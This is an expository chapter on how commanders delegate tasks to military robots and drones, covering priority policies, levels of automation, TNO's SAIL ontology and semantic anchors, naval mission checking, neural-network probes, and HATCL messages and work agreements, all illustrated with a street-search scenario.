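### Priorities for situations nobody foresaw

Sometimes a commander has no single goal in mind, or has to give instructions long before anyone knows the circumstances. For these cases, Miller proposes a policy, a set of statements about how much the commander values different outcomes. Miller and colleagues built a system that used a policy to prioritize requests for information when allocating bandwidth on a military communications network.

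The commander writes rules that give each kind of request an importance. A rule can refer to who wants the information, where it comes from, where it is going and what it is about. One rule might give weather requests an importance of 0.2, while a more specific rule gives 0.8 to those that belong to a reconnaissance task and ask for data from a particular satellite for a particular division. The system uses the first rule that matches, so the commander normally puts the most specific rules at the top. A final rule can give every other request 0.1.

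Higher commanders have policies as well. In Miller's example, a request gets 0.9 from the commander directly responsible for it and 0.5 from the next one up. That superior's value replaces the lower one, so the request now has an importance of 0.5. The commander above them assigns 0.7 and has chosen to average the two values:

(0.5 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.6

The network therefore treats a request that seemed almost vital to its own commander as moderately important. The system can also use a request's importance as its maximum score and award part of that score for partial success, such as data that arrive late or in less detail.

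A policy would help a robot that has lost radio contact, because the robot could use it to compare options that no order mentioned. But the numbers may imply trade-offs that the commander never intended. Suppose the patrol leader assigns 0.9 to reaching an injured person and 0.3 to searching an ordinary house. A robot that adds up the scores would prefer searching four ordinary houses, worth 1.2, to reaching the injured person. The leader could raise the first number, but enough houses would still outweigh it. An absolute rule should therefore be a prohibition or a requirement instead of a large number.

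### Why one level of automation is too crude

Many engineers use levels of automation to describe how people and machines divide work. On Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale, a machine at level 10 acts without needing anyone's approval, and one at level 7 acts and then reports what it did. Miller objects that such a scale describes the relationship between person and machine but hardly covers what each is doing.

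A later model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens assigns a separate level of automation to each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) applies this model to THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles. THAAD has fairly high automation in the first three stages but low automation in the last, so a person controls whether it carries out an action.

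Miller and Parasuraman go further, arguing that a level of automation is a pattern of roles and permissions across tasks. The four stages are broad groups of tasks, which a designer can divide into much smaller ones. For example, the designer can specify that a robot chooses where to point its camera and tells the operator what it chose, instead of giving it "high" automation for acquiring information.

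Each task, large or small, can then have its own degree of authority. Between full authority and none, Miller places five more:

- Inform: the subordinate acts and reports, but the supervisor cannot overrule it.
- Override: it acts unless the supervisor steps in.
- Approval: it submits a plan and waits for permission.
- Recommend: it proposes a plan, and the supervisor decides what to do and who does it.
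- Monitor: the supervisor makes the plan, and the subordinate only comments.

Miller illustrates this with a drone that has to photograph a target. The software might need approval to launch an aircraft, have full authority to fly it to the target, and only recommend how to take the pictures. Authority can also depend on the resource. A subordinate might use its company's drone freely but have to ask for the battalion's. In Miller's example, the rules of engagement require at least approval for any task that involves releasing a weapon.

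UGV 1 could similarly have full authority to drive to house 7 but need approval to enter it. No single number describes that arrangement. A Defense Science Board task force advising the Pentagon made much the same complaint in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy and called them counter-productive, partly because they wrongly imply that a vehicle can operate at one level for an entire mission. The task force recommended dividing the work explicitly between people and computers, in ways that may change with the phase of the mission and the level of command.

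Levels of automation are still used, mainly because they make discussion easier. Van Tuijn and colleagues adapted an eight-level scale from NASA and named the levels, from least to most automation: human, operated, informed, task delegation, play delegation, goal delegation, mission delegation with veto, and mission delegation. They built interfaces for controlling a fleet of uncrewed boats through task delegation and goal delegation, and showed them to two naval experts in a scenario with growing time pressure. Neither level was clearly better throughout. They then designed a mixture in which the automation gathers and interprets information largely by itself, but people approve safety-critical actions. Two more experts confirmed that the best level depended on the context and the stage of the decision.

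Four experts are a very small sample, and van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated the mixed design, but their result agrees with Miller's argument. The level names also combine two separate choices. On this scale, "goal delegation" means both that people give the machine a goal and that they can intervene only after it has begun to act. A patrol leader may want to give UGV 1 a goal and still approve its plan before it moves. Levels are useful for comparing designs in a meeting, but an order must state the tasks and the authority over each one.

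### Fitting the detail to the situation

Time is usually the tightest limit on how much a supervisor can specify. Miller and colleagues compare calling a play during a basketball game with discussing it in a time-out or developing it in the locker room. A pilot in flight could send an uncrewed wingman to "reconnoiter" an area with one quick command, leaving the aircraft to choose its path and speed. This saves time but is less precise. Reviewing the machine's plan takes longer still, but Miller expects it to give the supervisor a better understanding of what will happen and perhaps a better result. The patrol leader should therefore prepare and check a few plays in detail at the base, then call them by name in the street.

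A commander's rank also affects how much time they have for each machine. Miller and colleagues suggest that a lieutenant colonel with many vehicles might be restricted to high-level tasks, while a captain with a few would want to review even the smallest steps.

Trust should determine which parts of the order need detail. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that a delegator may trust some of the delegate's abilities and not others, and can keep the work that depends on the weaker ones. If UGV 1 plans routes well but often mistakes a sleeping person for a pile of blankets, the leader can leave the route open and have the operator check every room. A longer order would not prevent that mistake, because more instructions can make up for poor planning but not for poor perception.

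Parasuraman and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and others that shows the danger of letting an unreliable machine propose decisions for a person to approve. Participants in a simulated battle had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. Some received only relevant information, such as distances. Others received recommendations, as a ranked list, the three best options or a single best choice. The recommendations were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

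Correct recommendations made people more accurate, and reliable ones also made them faster. When a recommendation was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with information alone. The drop was larger when the aid was right 80% of the time, apparently because people had come to rely on it. Parasuraman and colleagues advise automating the collection and analysis of information as far as necessary, but automating high-risk decisions only moderately unless the automation is almost perfectly reliable. The participants chose targets themselves rather than delegating a task to a robot, so the figures may not apply to the street search. Still, an operator who has approved twenty good plans from UGV 1 may not read the next one closely.

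A more basic objection is that air combat may leave no time to delegate and review at all. Dudek and Schulte, in *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, note that the situation can change within minutes or even seconds, while the pilot is also flying an aircraft. Giving the drones more authority would speed things up, but Dudek and Schulte question whether the pilot would still be in meaningful control.

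Their own scheme keeps the order short. The pilot always specifies an action and a target, and gives a criterion for success only if the action does not already imply one. Constraints are optional. The pilot also either names an aircraft or says when the task should happen and lets the system find a suitable one.

Air forces are now testing orders of this kind in flight. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A, a combat drone made by Anduril. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who gave the drone high-level directives. The test showed that a fighter pilot can direct a drone this way, but the workload problem remains. Two months later, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US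 Air Force acquisition officer, warned that operators in general already face more mental work than they can handle in real time. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports his view that the Air Force still has to simplify a very complex battle for the pilot directing such drones.

Short orders therefore resolve only half of the objection. A pilot may have time to call a play but not to judge the plan that comes back. In van Tuijn and colleagues' design for the boats, a safety-critical action goes ahead once a person approves it or a visible countdown runs out. If a pilot were too busy to respond, the action would go ahead without their approval. When a decision is reserved for a person, the machine should not go ahead without an answer, just as a robot on the street should not when it has lost its radio link. In the air, this may mean losing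 a target or even the drone, and the commander has to accept that risk before the flight.

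## Describing tasks so that people and machines read them alike

A rule such as "stay out of occupied houses" has no effect unless something in the robot's software corresponds to it. The patrol leader thinks about houses, residents and safety, while UGV 1's software handles coordinates, speed limits and detection scores. Somebody has to connect the two before the search, and the leader should be able to inspect the connections. SAIL, TNO's software layer between people and autonomous systems, makes these connections with an ontology of delegation and a set of translations for each vehicle.

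### From a goal to something the vehicle can do

In the original SAIL design, van Diggelen and colleagues separate the skills a robot needs for its own task, such as planning a path, from those it needs as a team member. Add-on modules supply the teaming skills, for example by turning "secure the area" into commands the robot can process. The 2021 version, described by Haije and colleagues, makes translation the core of the system. A central server connects the operator's screen to the vehicles and translates the operator's requests for the robots and the robots' detections for the operator.

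SAIL uses a play ontology to describe delegated tasks. The ontology draws on TNO's chapter on DASH, *Delegation in Human-Machine Teaming* (van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues, 2021). Encoding an order takes five steps.

1. The commander's overall intention becomes a goal.
2. A play realises the goal by describing one way of reaching it.
3. The play splits into play tasks, which describe the course of action in more detail. Any play task can split again.
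4. Constraints limit the vehicle's freedom in carrying out the play.
5. Each play task at the lowest level has a semantic anchor, which is code that links it to an "agent task", one the vehicle can already perform.

The vehicle's capabilities determine how far the play must be split. A capable robot may accept "search house 7" as a single agent task, while a simpler one needs separate tasks for driving, looking and mapping. The street search could produce the following tree.

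- **Goal:** maps of all twelve houses within 60 minutes
  - **Play:** search the street with two robots and a drone
    - **Play task:** search houses 1 to 6 (UGV 1)
      - **Play task:** search one house, repeated for each house
        - Drive to the front door
        - Check for people
        - Enter
        - Map the rooms
    - **Play task:** search houses 7 to 12 (UGV 2), split in the same way
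    - **Play task:** watch the street (UAV 3)

The next table shows anchors for UGV 1, including those for three constraints. The names and values on the right are invented.

| In the play | In UGV 1's software |
|---|---|
| Drive to the front door | `navigate_to(door)` |
| Check for people | `detect_people()`, which returns a probability |
| Enter | `navigate_to(hall)`, available only while `entry_permitted` is true |
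| Map the rooms | `explore_and_map(house_outline)` |
| Constraint: drive safely | `min_vehicle_distance = 1.0` (metres) |
| Constraint: do not enter an occupied house without permission | `entry_permitted` is false unless the probability is below 0.05 or the patrol leader gives permission |
| Constraint: withdraw if nobody answers | `answer_timeout = 60` (seconds), then leave and mark the house as unsearched |

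The anchor for occupied houses depends on a threshold that the patrol leader never stated. The robot cannot be certain that a house is empty, so somebody has to choose the probability of occupancy below which it may treat the house as empty. If a programmer chose 50%, the robot could enter a home after calculating a 40% chance that someone was inside. The choice looks like a technical setting, but the patrol leader should make it because it affects residents' safety and privacy.

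TNO demonstrated the original SAIL with a simulated swarm of surveillance drones around a military base. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications*, an undated web page, mentions a prototype delegation system already in use between people and robots. These examples suggest that such a system can run, but they don't measure how often a commander and a machine understand an order the same way.

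### A general core and the parts that change

Van Diggelen and colleagues' design of SAIL separates general concepts from those of a particular mission. A top ontology holds concepts that any team could use, including actor, plan, goal and action. A domain ontology adds the specific actors, tasks and plans of one field. In the street search, UGV 1 is an actor and mapping a room is an action. For mine hunting, developers would substitute underwater vehicles and sonar searches, but a rule forbidding an actor to perform an action would keep the same form. Each message in HATCL, SAIL's message language, names its ontology so that the receiving software can look up the terms.

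The 2021 version also draws on two other TNO ontologies, CD-ROM and the Tasking Ontology. CD-ROM describes the components of an autonomous system and the capabilities they provide. The Tasking Ontology describes how tasks split into subtasks and how they relate to capabilities. Suppose a robot must detect people in a dark cellar, and a thermal camera would let it do so without light. If only UGV 1 has such a camera, software with both ontologies has the information to rule out UGV 2.

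TNO had not automated that choice by the end of 2021. The operator still had to find out which team member was capable and available, and Haije and colleagues proposed that a central function do this later. An ontology of capabilities also has to be kept up to date. If a stone breaks UGV 1's thermal camera during the search, a record made at the base will still list the camera as working.

### How a semantic anchor works

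Van Diggelen and colleagues explain anchors with a very simple robot, whose program endlessly repeats three actions: turn left, turn right and move straight. A team member wants to prohibit left turns, but nothing in the program can represent that wish. The developer therefore adds a variable, `tl_permitted`, and changes the program so that the robot turns left only when the variable is true. The anchor then connects the shared language to the variable:

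`prohibited(turn_left) -> tl_permitted = false`

Another robot may have no such variable and instead decide where to go using a map of how desirable each position is. For this robot, the anchor would assign a low desirability to the positions on its left.

The operator gives both robots the same order, but one may follow it less strictly. One robot's variable rules out every left turn. The other robot only gives the left a low score on its map, so it might still go there if everywhere else scored worse. Its left also changes each time it turns, so the anchor has to keep updating the map. An operator whose screen shows only "left turns prohibited" would not know about either difficulty. For an absolute rule, the developer should use an anchor that blocks the action outright.

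An anchor can also leave out part of a word's meaning. Haije and colleagues' setting for "safely", 1 metre from other vehicles, does not protect a child on the pavement or a resident behind a door. If UGV 1 has a similar setting for people, the developer can anchor "safely" to both settings. If it does not, the screen should display the order as "keep 1 metre from vehicles", so that the patrol leader can see that it does not cover people and keep them away by other means.

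Anchors also translate the machine's data into the operator's terms. An operator may ask to be told about anyone wearing a particular logo, while the robot has separate functions for detecting people and logos. The anchor has to combine the two detections into the event the operator asked for. Haije and colleagues use the term "information sharing anchors" for anchors that exchange such data. Delegation anchors assign goals, plays, tasks and constraints to the machine. If a vehicle had many information sharing anchors but few delegation anchors, the operator would know a great deal about what it was doing but be able to change very little.

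Armed forces buy vehicles from many manufacturers and cannot make all of them design for SAIL. Haije and colleagues therefore want anchors to require few changes to a vehicle, and ideally none if the manufacturer provides a sufficiently detailed application programming interface (API), the set of commands and data that a system makes available to other software. An API may not be enough, however, because the developer in the left-turn example had to alter the robot's own program. A buyer who wants to prohibit something should find out before the purchase whether anything in the vehicle can enforce the prohibition.

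Anchors tend to be independent, so developers can add them one at a time, but the orders that pass through them often conflict. For example, UGV 1 may have to reach house 4 while staying at least 1 metre from vehicles, when the only way to the door runs between two parked cars. The robot would be stuck even though each anchor worked correctly.

### Checking an order for contradictions

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, develops a Mission Execution Ontology for naval drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The arms manufacturer Raytheon funded the project and took part in it. Planners repeat the method's three steps until the order is ready.

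1. They write the order in a form that people can understand and software can read.
2. They test it for logical coherence.
3. They run it in a simulation with a visual display, to see whether the vehicle could carry it out.

For the first step, planners use the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a structured vocabulary close to ordinary naval terms. Software can convert AVCL to and from the command languages of many robots. Planners then translate the mission into the Web Ontology Language, a standard for describing concepts and relations on the web. The ontology's main concepts are mission, goal, intended outcome, constraint, end condition, vehicle and vehicle feature. Every statement has a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "search of house 7 – has constraint – no entry if occupied".

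Some of these relations are asserted, meaning that a planner wrote them down, and software infers others from those. Planners can look for contradictions with the ontology editor Protégé and use the query language SPARQL to check whether an order meets its prerequisites and the rules of engagement. In the street search, a query could list every robot that has a task in a dark cellar but no recorded thermal camera. The problem with the parked cars is harder to catch this way because somebody would have to enter the width of the gap. A simulation with an accurate map of the street would be more likely to expose it.

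The order also has to state what happens after each goal. Every goal ends in success, failure or an exception, and each outcome leads to another phase of the mission. Brutzman and colleagues added the exception for cases where the vehicle has broken an ethical constraint or is about to. If UGV 1's goal is "enter house 4", it could map the rooms once it succeeds. If it fails, perhaps because the door is locked, it could report this and go to the next house. If there is an exception, such as a person in the hall, it could stop and wait for the patrol leader.

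The school tried a more ambitious approach before adopting this simple logic. Its first underwater robot, Phoenix, went to sea in the mid-1990s with software that imitated a submarine commander's reasoning in predicate logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. Phoenix worked well, but the researchers realised that they could not, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they used a finite set of states, which let them check every possible outcome.

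In one of the school's missions, a person and a robot recover a sailor in eight phases. If every phase has three outcomes and none repeats, the mission can unfold in at most 3⁸, or 6,561, ways, few enough for a computer to check them all quickly. If a phase can repeat, the number of ways is unlimited unless the phase has a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of attempts, a deadline or a low battery.

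Such a check covers the order's logic but not the accuracy of the robot's reports. If UGV 1 reports that a house is empty when somebody is asleep upstairs, it will follow a path that the planners approved and enter an occupied home. The planners would have proved that the robot responds correctly to the outcome "empty", not that it can recognise an empty house.

### Four naval missions

Brutzman and colleagues developed four missions of increasing difficulty to see what the vocabulary had to express.

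In the simplest mission, an aerial or surface drone helps a ship recover a sailor who has fallen overboard. The drone is close enough for a person to take control immediately, and it must not get in the rescuers' way. While encoding this mission, the researchers found that they needed a chronological diagram of its phases to make sense of the formal version. A description that software can process may still be hard for a person to review.

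The second mission sends a drone over the horizon to find and follow a lifeboat. Contact may fail, so the order has to include default behaviour. The researchers grouped related subtasks within one phase without having to change the three-outcome logic. They also found that an order could contain several constraints, but combining them took careful thought.

In a third mission, pirates try to seize a merchant ship. The uncrewed vehicle follows them, issues warnings and may eventually use lethal force if a person authorises it. It repeats some decisions over a long period, so the researchers added points where a person must decide, partly to stop the mission from getting stuck. They also had to consider what the vehicle should do when it runs low on fuel or ammunition.

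In the last mission, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's electronic signals. In one version, the robots sense a threat, decide and act, and so attack the hospital ship. In the other, they observe, orient, decide and act. When orienting, they compare the signals with other information about the ship's identity, and a person must authorise lethal force. The robots therefore report the threat and search for the real enemy.

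The comparison is a persuasive illustration, but the researchers determined the outcome by how they designed the two versions. One has no proper identification step and does not ask a person, so it is bound to fall for the trick. A test would have to include ambiguous signals, time pressure and a human supervisor who might also be deceived.

The missions exposed gaps in the vocabulary. AVCL's SampleEnvironment goal was an awkward description of looking for ships, and its MonitorTransmissions goal did not distinguish sending from receiving. Some repeated phases also needed clearer stopping conditions. Brutzman and colleagues judged the method feasible but acknowledged that they still had to demonstrate it for all the missions, including the ethical checks.

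The naval checks can reveal that an order contradicts itself or leaves an outcome without a next step. SAIL's anchors determine which setting changes in a particular vehicle when a person says "safely". A scheme for the street search would need both, because an order has to make sense and also be translated correctly into the vehicle's settings.

### Describing trust and autonomy

A more recent ontology from the Open University of the Netherlands, *Responsible Human-AI Teaming in Military Operations Model* (2026), represents how people and AI agents in a team behave and interact, including their autonomy, trust and the feedback between them. It treats the team as a complex adaptive system, whose members keep changing in response to each other. *FHATMO*, a related paper, proposes an ontology for representing and assessing feedback in military teams.

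These concepts would let the patrol leader record that trust in UGV 2 fell after it missed someone in house 8. TNO's play ontology does not cover such changes in trust. The leader would still need a play, constraints and anchors to make the robot search house 9 differently.

A simulation offers an idea of how trust could affect delegation. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, modelled a person and an AI system planning a strike on an air-defence network in a coastal city. The AI's authority U changes at the rate

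dU/dt = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

where T is the person's trust, S is their shared awareness of the situation and σ is the uncertainty of the environment. The constants k₁, k₂ and k₃ set the weight of each. With the starting values in the example, the rate is

0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18

so the AI's authority, initially 0.20, begins to grow. It rose cautiously for the first half-hour of the simulated planning, until trust collapsed and the system abruptly withdrew it. Maathuis and Cools chose the equations and values for a hypothetical operation, so the result depends on their assumptions about trust and does not come from observing a crew.

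Numbers like these also need to be tied to specific permissions. If UGV 1's authority rises from 0.2 to 0.3, somebody has to decide what else the robot may now do. It might be allowed to choose its own route but still not to enter a house. Without a list of what each number permits, the robot's software cannot use the number, and a commander cannot tell what they have delegated.

### Where the translation breaks down

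The play ontology lets developers split a task until the vehicle has almost nothing left to decide. Haije and colleagues warn that this would ignore any intelligence the vehicle has. Like any closed order, the play would then fail at the first obstacle nobody foresaw. Developers should stop splitting at the highest-level task the vehicle performs reliably, and express the limits that matter as constraints.

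Another difficulty is that fixed message types can carry only the information their developers planned for. In SAIL, a message about a detection always contains a label, a confidence score, an image and an identification number. Developers know exactly what to expect, which makes the software easier to write and check. But when UGV 1 finds an injured person, the operator may want to know the person's position, and the message has no field for it. A developer would have to extend the message or define a new one, which is not practical during a search.

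TNO added a more flexible message type for questions that the fixed types do not cover. The sender can request any piece of information, which gives developers more freedom, but the vehicle ignores the request if the information is not in its database. An operator who gets no reply may not know whether the vehicle lacks the information or has lost its link. A reply of "not available" would be safer.

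Some words have no anchor in the machine. Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that people and machines can communicate only information that somebody can anchor there. The patrol leader may want UGV 1 to treat residents respectfully, but no robot has a setting for respect. The leader could instead ask for specific behaviour, such as a slow approach, a spoken announcement and no filming in bedrooms. If the vehicle cannot do these things, a person should deal with the residents.

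A partial anchor is often more dangerous than a missing one. When SAIL finds no translation, it can report the failure, and the operator can rephrase the order. When it translates "safely" only as a distance from vehicles, the vehicle accepts the order and nobody gets a warning that the translation leaves out people on the pavement.

### Neural networks have no obvious place for an anchor

The anchors described so far attach a word to a variable, map or function that a programmer can find. In a neural network, a concept usually corresponds to a pattern of activity across many elements, each of which takes part in many other patterns. Van Diggelen and colleagues left open how to connect HATCL to such a network.

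Vision-language-action models have made the question more practical. These neural networks take camera images and an instruction in words and directly produce a robot's movements. An operator could tell such a model to "search the house safely" without any ontology. This is convenient, but nobody could look up what distance the robot would keep from a person, or whether the word "safely" had any effect. These models also struggle when the lighting, the camera position or the objects change, as Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*.

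Lu, Li and their colleagues tried to read symbols from OpenVLA, a model of this type, while it controlled a simulated robot arm that placed a bowl on a plate. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the activity of one layer of the network as input:

ŷ = σ(Wh + b)

Here h is a list of 4,096 numbers describing the layer's activity at one moment. Training sets the weights W and b, and the function σ turns each result into a value between 0 and 1. Each value in ŷ estimates whether a statement such as "the bowl is on the plate" is true. The researchers trained two probes for each of 33 layers, one for the objects and one for the robot's actions. They then passed the statements to DIARC, a system that reasons with symbols and could, for example, detect a contradiction if a bowl was reported to be both on a plate and in a drawer.

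The probes were more than 90% accurate in most layers. But the ten tasks used the same objects, mostly in the same places, and the training data came only from successful attempts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of variety made the classification much easier. Accuracy can also mislead when a statement is rarely true. If the robot holds the bowl in 5% of the frames, a probe that always outputs "false" is 95% accurate. The researchers removed only statements that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of frames. The experiment is encouraging, but a commander could not rely on such a probe in an unfamiliar house.

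A probe can also find information that the network does not use. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, addressed this by changing the activity as well as reading it. Their method, MIND, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the robot model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. The researchers fixed a list of possible concepts beforehand, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". They then tested how well a feature matched a concept with two measures:

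precision = |F ∩ X| / |F|

recall = |F ∩ X| / |X|

F is the set of cases in which the feature is active, and X is the set in which the concept is true. If a feature is active 100 times and the gripper is about to close in 95 of those cases, the feature's precision is 0.95. If the gripper is about to close 380 times in all, the feature's recall is 95/380, or 0.25. A feature receives a name only if both measures are high enough and the name also holds in attempts that were not used to choose it.

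For concepts that describe a decision, Ahmed and colleagues then held a feature at a high value while the robot was running and checked whether it moved as the feature's name describes. In OpenVLA, it did so for twelve of fourteen motion concepts. The share of steps in the expected direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random features of the same strength did not steer the arm. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy that the name describes something the network uses.

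The named features can also help explain a failure. If a gripper closes too early and misses the bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the network misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too soon. If the "closing" feature is active but the "gripper near bowl" feature is not, MIND classifies the failure as a premature decision to close. On π0.5, another robot model, a detector using the named features scored 0.991 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of failures from successes. A detector using all the network's activity scored 0.988 and raised twice as many false alarms.

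Researchers disagree about how many meaningful features these networks contain. Earlier in 2026, Swann and colleagues concluded that most features were memorised, responding only to a few particular scenes or attempts. At most one in ten was general, and in OpenVLA the share was below one in two hundred. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to the method Swann's group used, which averaged the activity for each camera frame and had people name features by inspecting examples. Their own results support that explanation for robot arms handling objects. The tests did not cover the concepts a robot needs to recognise an occupied house.

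In SAIL's terms, a reliable named feature could become an information sharing anchor that alerts the operator when the robot is about to close its gripper or enter a room. A delegation anchor would have to change the network's behaviour. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) is part of work that tries to control robots by intervening in their networks as they run. But making an arm move down is far simpler than enforcing "do not enter an occupied house without permission", which depends on what is in the house and what the patrol leader has said. Engineers would also have to recheck the feature names whenever they retrained the network.

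For the street search, developers should therefore enforce prohibitions outside the neural network. Conventional software can check each movement command before it reaches UGV 1's wheels and block any that would take the robot through a door while `entry_permitted` is false. It can enforce the 1-metre distance with a separate sensor. Deciding whether somebody is inside may still depend on a neural network, so the software should block entry whenever that network's output is uncertain, even if this leaves more houses for the soldiers to search.

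## Giving orders and recording what the machine has agreed to do

Once the order is in a form the robots can process, the operator has to send it and find out what each robot did with it. A robot may never receive the order, may be unable to translate it, or may have a reason not to carry it out. SAIL handles these cases with HATCL, the Human-Agent Teaming Communication Language. A successful exchange leaves a recorded commitment that both sides can check later.

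### What an agreement adds to reliance

If a patrol leader counts on a passing police drone without an agreement and the drone leaves, nobody gets a warning. Under strict delegation, Falcone and Castelfranchi's term for delegation by agreement, the patrol leader and the drone would both believe that the drone had committed to the task.

Longin and Nguyen argue in *Delegation as a communicative act* that delegation also changes what the receiver is permitted to do. For example, a mechanic may not repair a car until its owner asks. In their analysis, the delegator must therefore have the authority to grant permission, as well as want the job done. If UGV 1 sent UGV 2 a message asking it to enter house 7, that would not be enough to permit this, because UGV 1 has no authority over the house.

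Designers can use HATCL's messages to record who proposed what, who accepted it and when, even though they cannot easily inspect a robot's software for beliefs and intentions. The robot's acceptance is only a message and a stored rule, so the patrol leader is still responsible for the outcome.

### The messages

Van Diggelen and colleagues based HATCL on FIPA-ACL, an earlier language for messages between software agents. A message has nine fields: Performative, Sender, Receiver, In-reply-to, Content, Protocol, Ontology, Message-ID and Conversation-ID. The performative is the type of message and shows what the sender wants to achieve. The content may be a question, a statement or a work agreement. Most of the other fields help the software deliver the message and match it with its reply.

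HATCL has ten types of message:

- **Inform** gives another team member information, such as a battery level.
- **Query** asks for information once.
- **Subscribe** asks for every new piece of information on a subject.
- **Request** asks for an action, a task or a play.
- **Propose** offers a work agreement or suggests a correction, for example that a "person" the robot detected is really a doll.
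- **Accept** and **Reject** answer a proposal.
- **Understood** and **Not understood** answer an Inform message.
- **Cancel** withdraws an earlier message or agreement.

In TNO's simulation of drones guarding a base, the commander could speak, type or touch a screen to exchange these messages with an avatar representing the swarm.

### Three protocols and an automatic reply

A protocol sets out which replies are possible. Haije and colleagues describe three:

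1. After an Inform or Cancel message, the receiver replies Understood or Not understood.
2. After a Query, the receiver replies Inform, Reject or Not understood. If the reply is Inform, the first protocol applies, so the person who asked also confirms the answer.
3. After a Propose or Subscribe message, the receiver replies Accept, Reject or Not understood.

None of the three protocols covers Request, although operators use it to start a play. The original design treats a request as a work agreement for a single task, so the third protocol is the obvious one to use for it.

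The SAIL server itself replies "Not understood" if the receiver does not answer in time or the shared ontology cannot translate a concept. For example, if the operator asks UGV 1 about a soldier's cognitive workload and the robot has no such concept, the server replies immediately without forwarding the question, which halves the number of messages. The server cannot accept a proposal on a robot's behalf, because only the robot's own reply can confirm acceptance. Haije and colleagues suggest that the server could one day reject proposals automatically if the ontology included each team member's current capabilities.

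After a timeout, the operator cannot tell whether UGV 2 never received the order or accepted it and the reply was lost. In the second case, the robot is already carrying out an order that the operator thinks has failed. If the operator sends UGV 1 instead, both robots could end up in the same narrow hall. The operator should first try to find out what UGV 2 is doing, and should keep UGV 1 away if UGV 2 still does not answer.

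Permissions should also expire. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorising software agents, includes delegation that expires after a set period. If permission to enter house 7 lapsed after five minutes, a message delayed by half an hour could not send a robot into the house, where the family might by then have returned.

### Work agreements

In a work agreement, one team member, the debtor, owes it to another, the creditor, to do something or refrain from it whenever a condition holds. It can be written as

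WA = ⟨debtor, creditor, condition, O(action) or F(action), deadline⟩

where O stands for an obligation and F for a prohibition. Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018), in *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, also include acceptance and a lifespan, the period during which the agreement applies. They tested their framework with a disaster-response robot and report that it produced the adaptive team behaviour they wanted, although the tests also led them to refine it.

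The following agreements use two of van Diggelen and colleagues' examples, with invented details. The street is on the edge of a village.

| | WA-1 | WA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | UGV 2 | UAV 3 |
| Creditor | Operator | Patrol leader |
| Condition | UGV 2 detects a possibly hostile person | None; the rule always applies |
| Rule | O(report the position and send a picture) | F(fly over the village) |
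| Deadline | 10 seconds after detection | None |
| Lifespan | Until the search ends | Until the search ends |

WA-1 starts as a proposal, which UGV 2 can reject. If UGV 2 accepts, it has nothing to do under the agreement until it detects a possibly hostile person. The detection activates the obligation, and UGV 2 then has ten seconds to report. If it reports in time, it satisfies the agreement for that detection. Otherwise, it violates the agreement. The rule applies again when UGV 2 detects the next such person.

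The prohibition in WA-2, by contrast, takes effect as soon as UAV 3 accepts it, and one flight over the village violates it. UAV 3 satisfies the agreement only by reaching the end of the search without such a flight.

Either party can generally cancel an agreement, but van Diggelen and colleagues note that higher rules may restrict this. A military team needs such a restriction. The patrol leader could hardly rely on WA-2 if UAV 3 could cancel it in mid-flight, so the drone should only be able to request release.

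TNO's original prototype included a mechanism for work agreements. After rebuilding SAIL in 2021, Haije and colleagues listed a module for specifying these agreements as a possible addition, so the new version had a language for agreements but not yet a dedicated tool for writing them.

### Policies bind the whole team

Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a work agreement to a contract and a policy to a law. A policy applies to a whole group, whether or not each member has accepted it. *Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies*, by van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes how KAoS, a system for regulating software agents and robots, enforces such policies. An authorisation policy permits or forbids an action, and an obligation policy requires or waives it. In one example, every robot has to beep before it moves, to warn people nearby. The designer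 writes this rule once, outside the robots' own programs. Software on each robot then intercepts the robot's movements and applies the rule first. This works even for robots that are too simple to consider a proposal or that join the team later.

The patrol leader's strictest rules should therefore be policies. WA-2 binds only UAV 3, so a replacement drone could fly over the village until it had accepted an agreement of its own. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that work agreements could also express rules of engagement or military doctrine. But a machine can reject a proposed agreement, and it should not be able to reject the rules of engagement.

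Both policies and work agreements rely on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. It can define everything in terms of obligation:

F(a) = O(¬a)

P(a) = ¬O(¬a)

A prohibition on action a is an obligation not to do a, and a permission P(a) is the absence of that prohibition. Under this definition, a robot may do anything that no rule forbids. If nobody has mentioned the neighbours' garden, UGV 2 may drive through it. For sensitive actions such as entering a house, the patrol leader should start with a general prohibition and lift it one house at a time.

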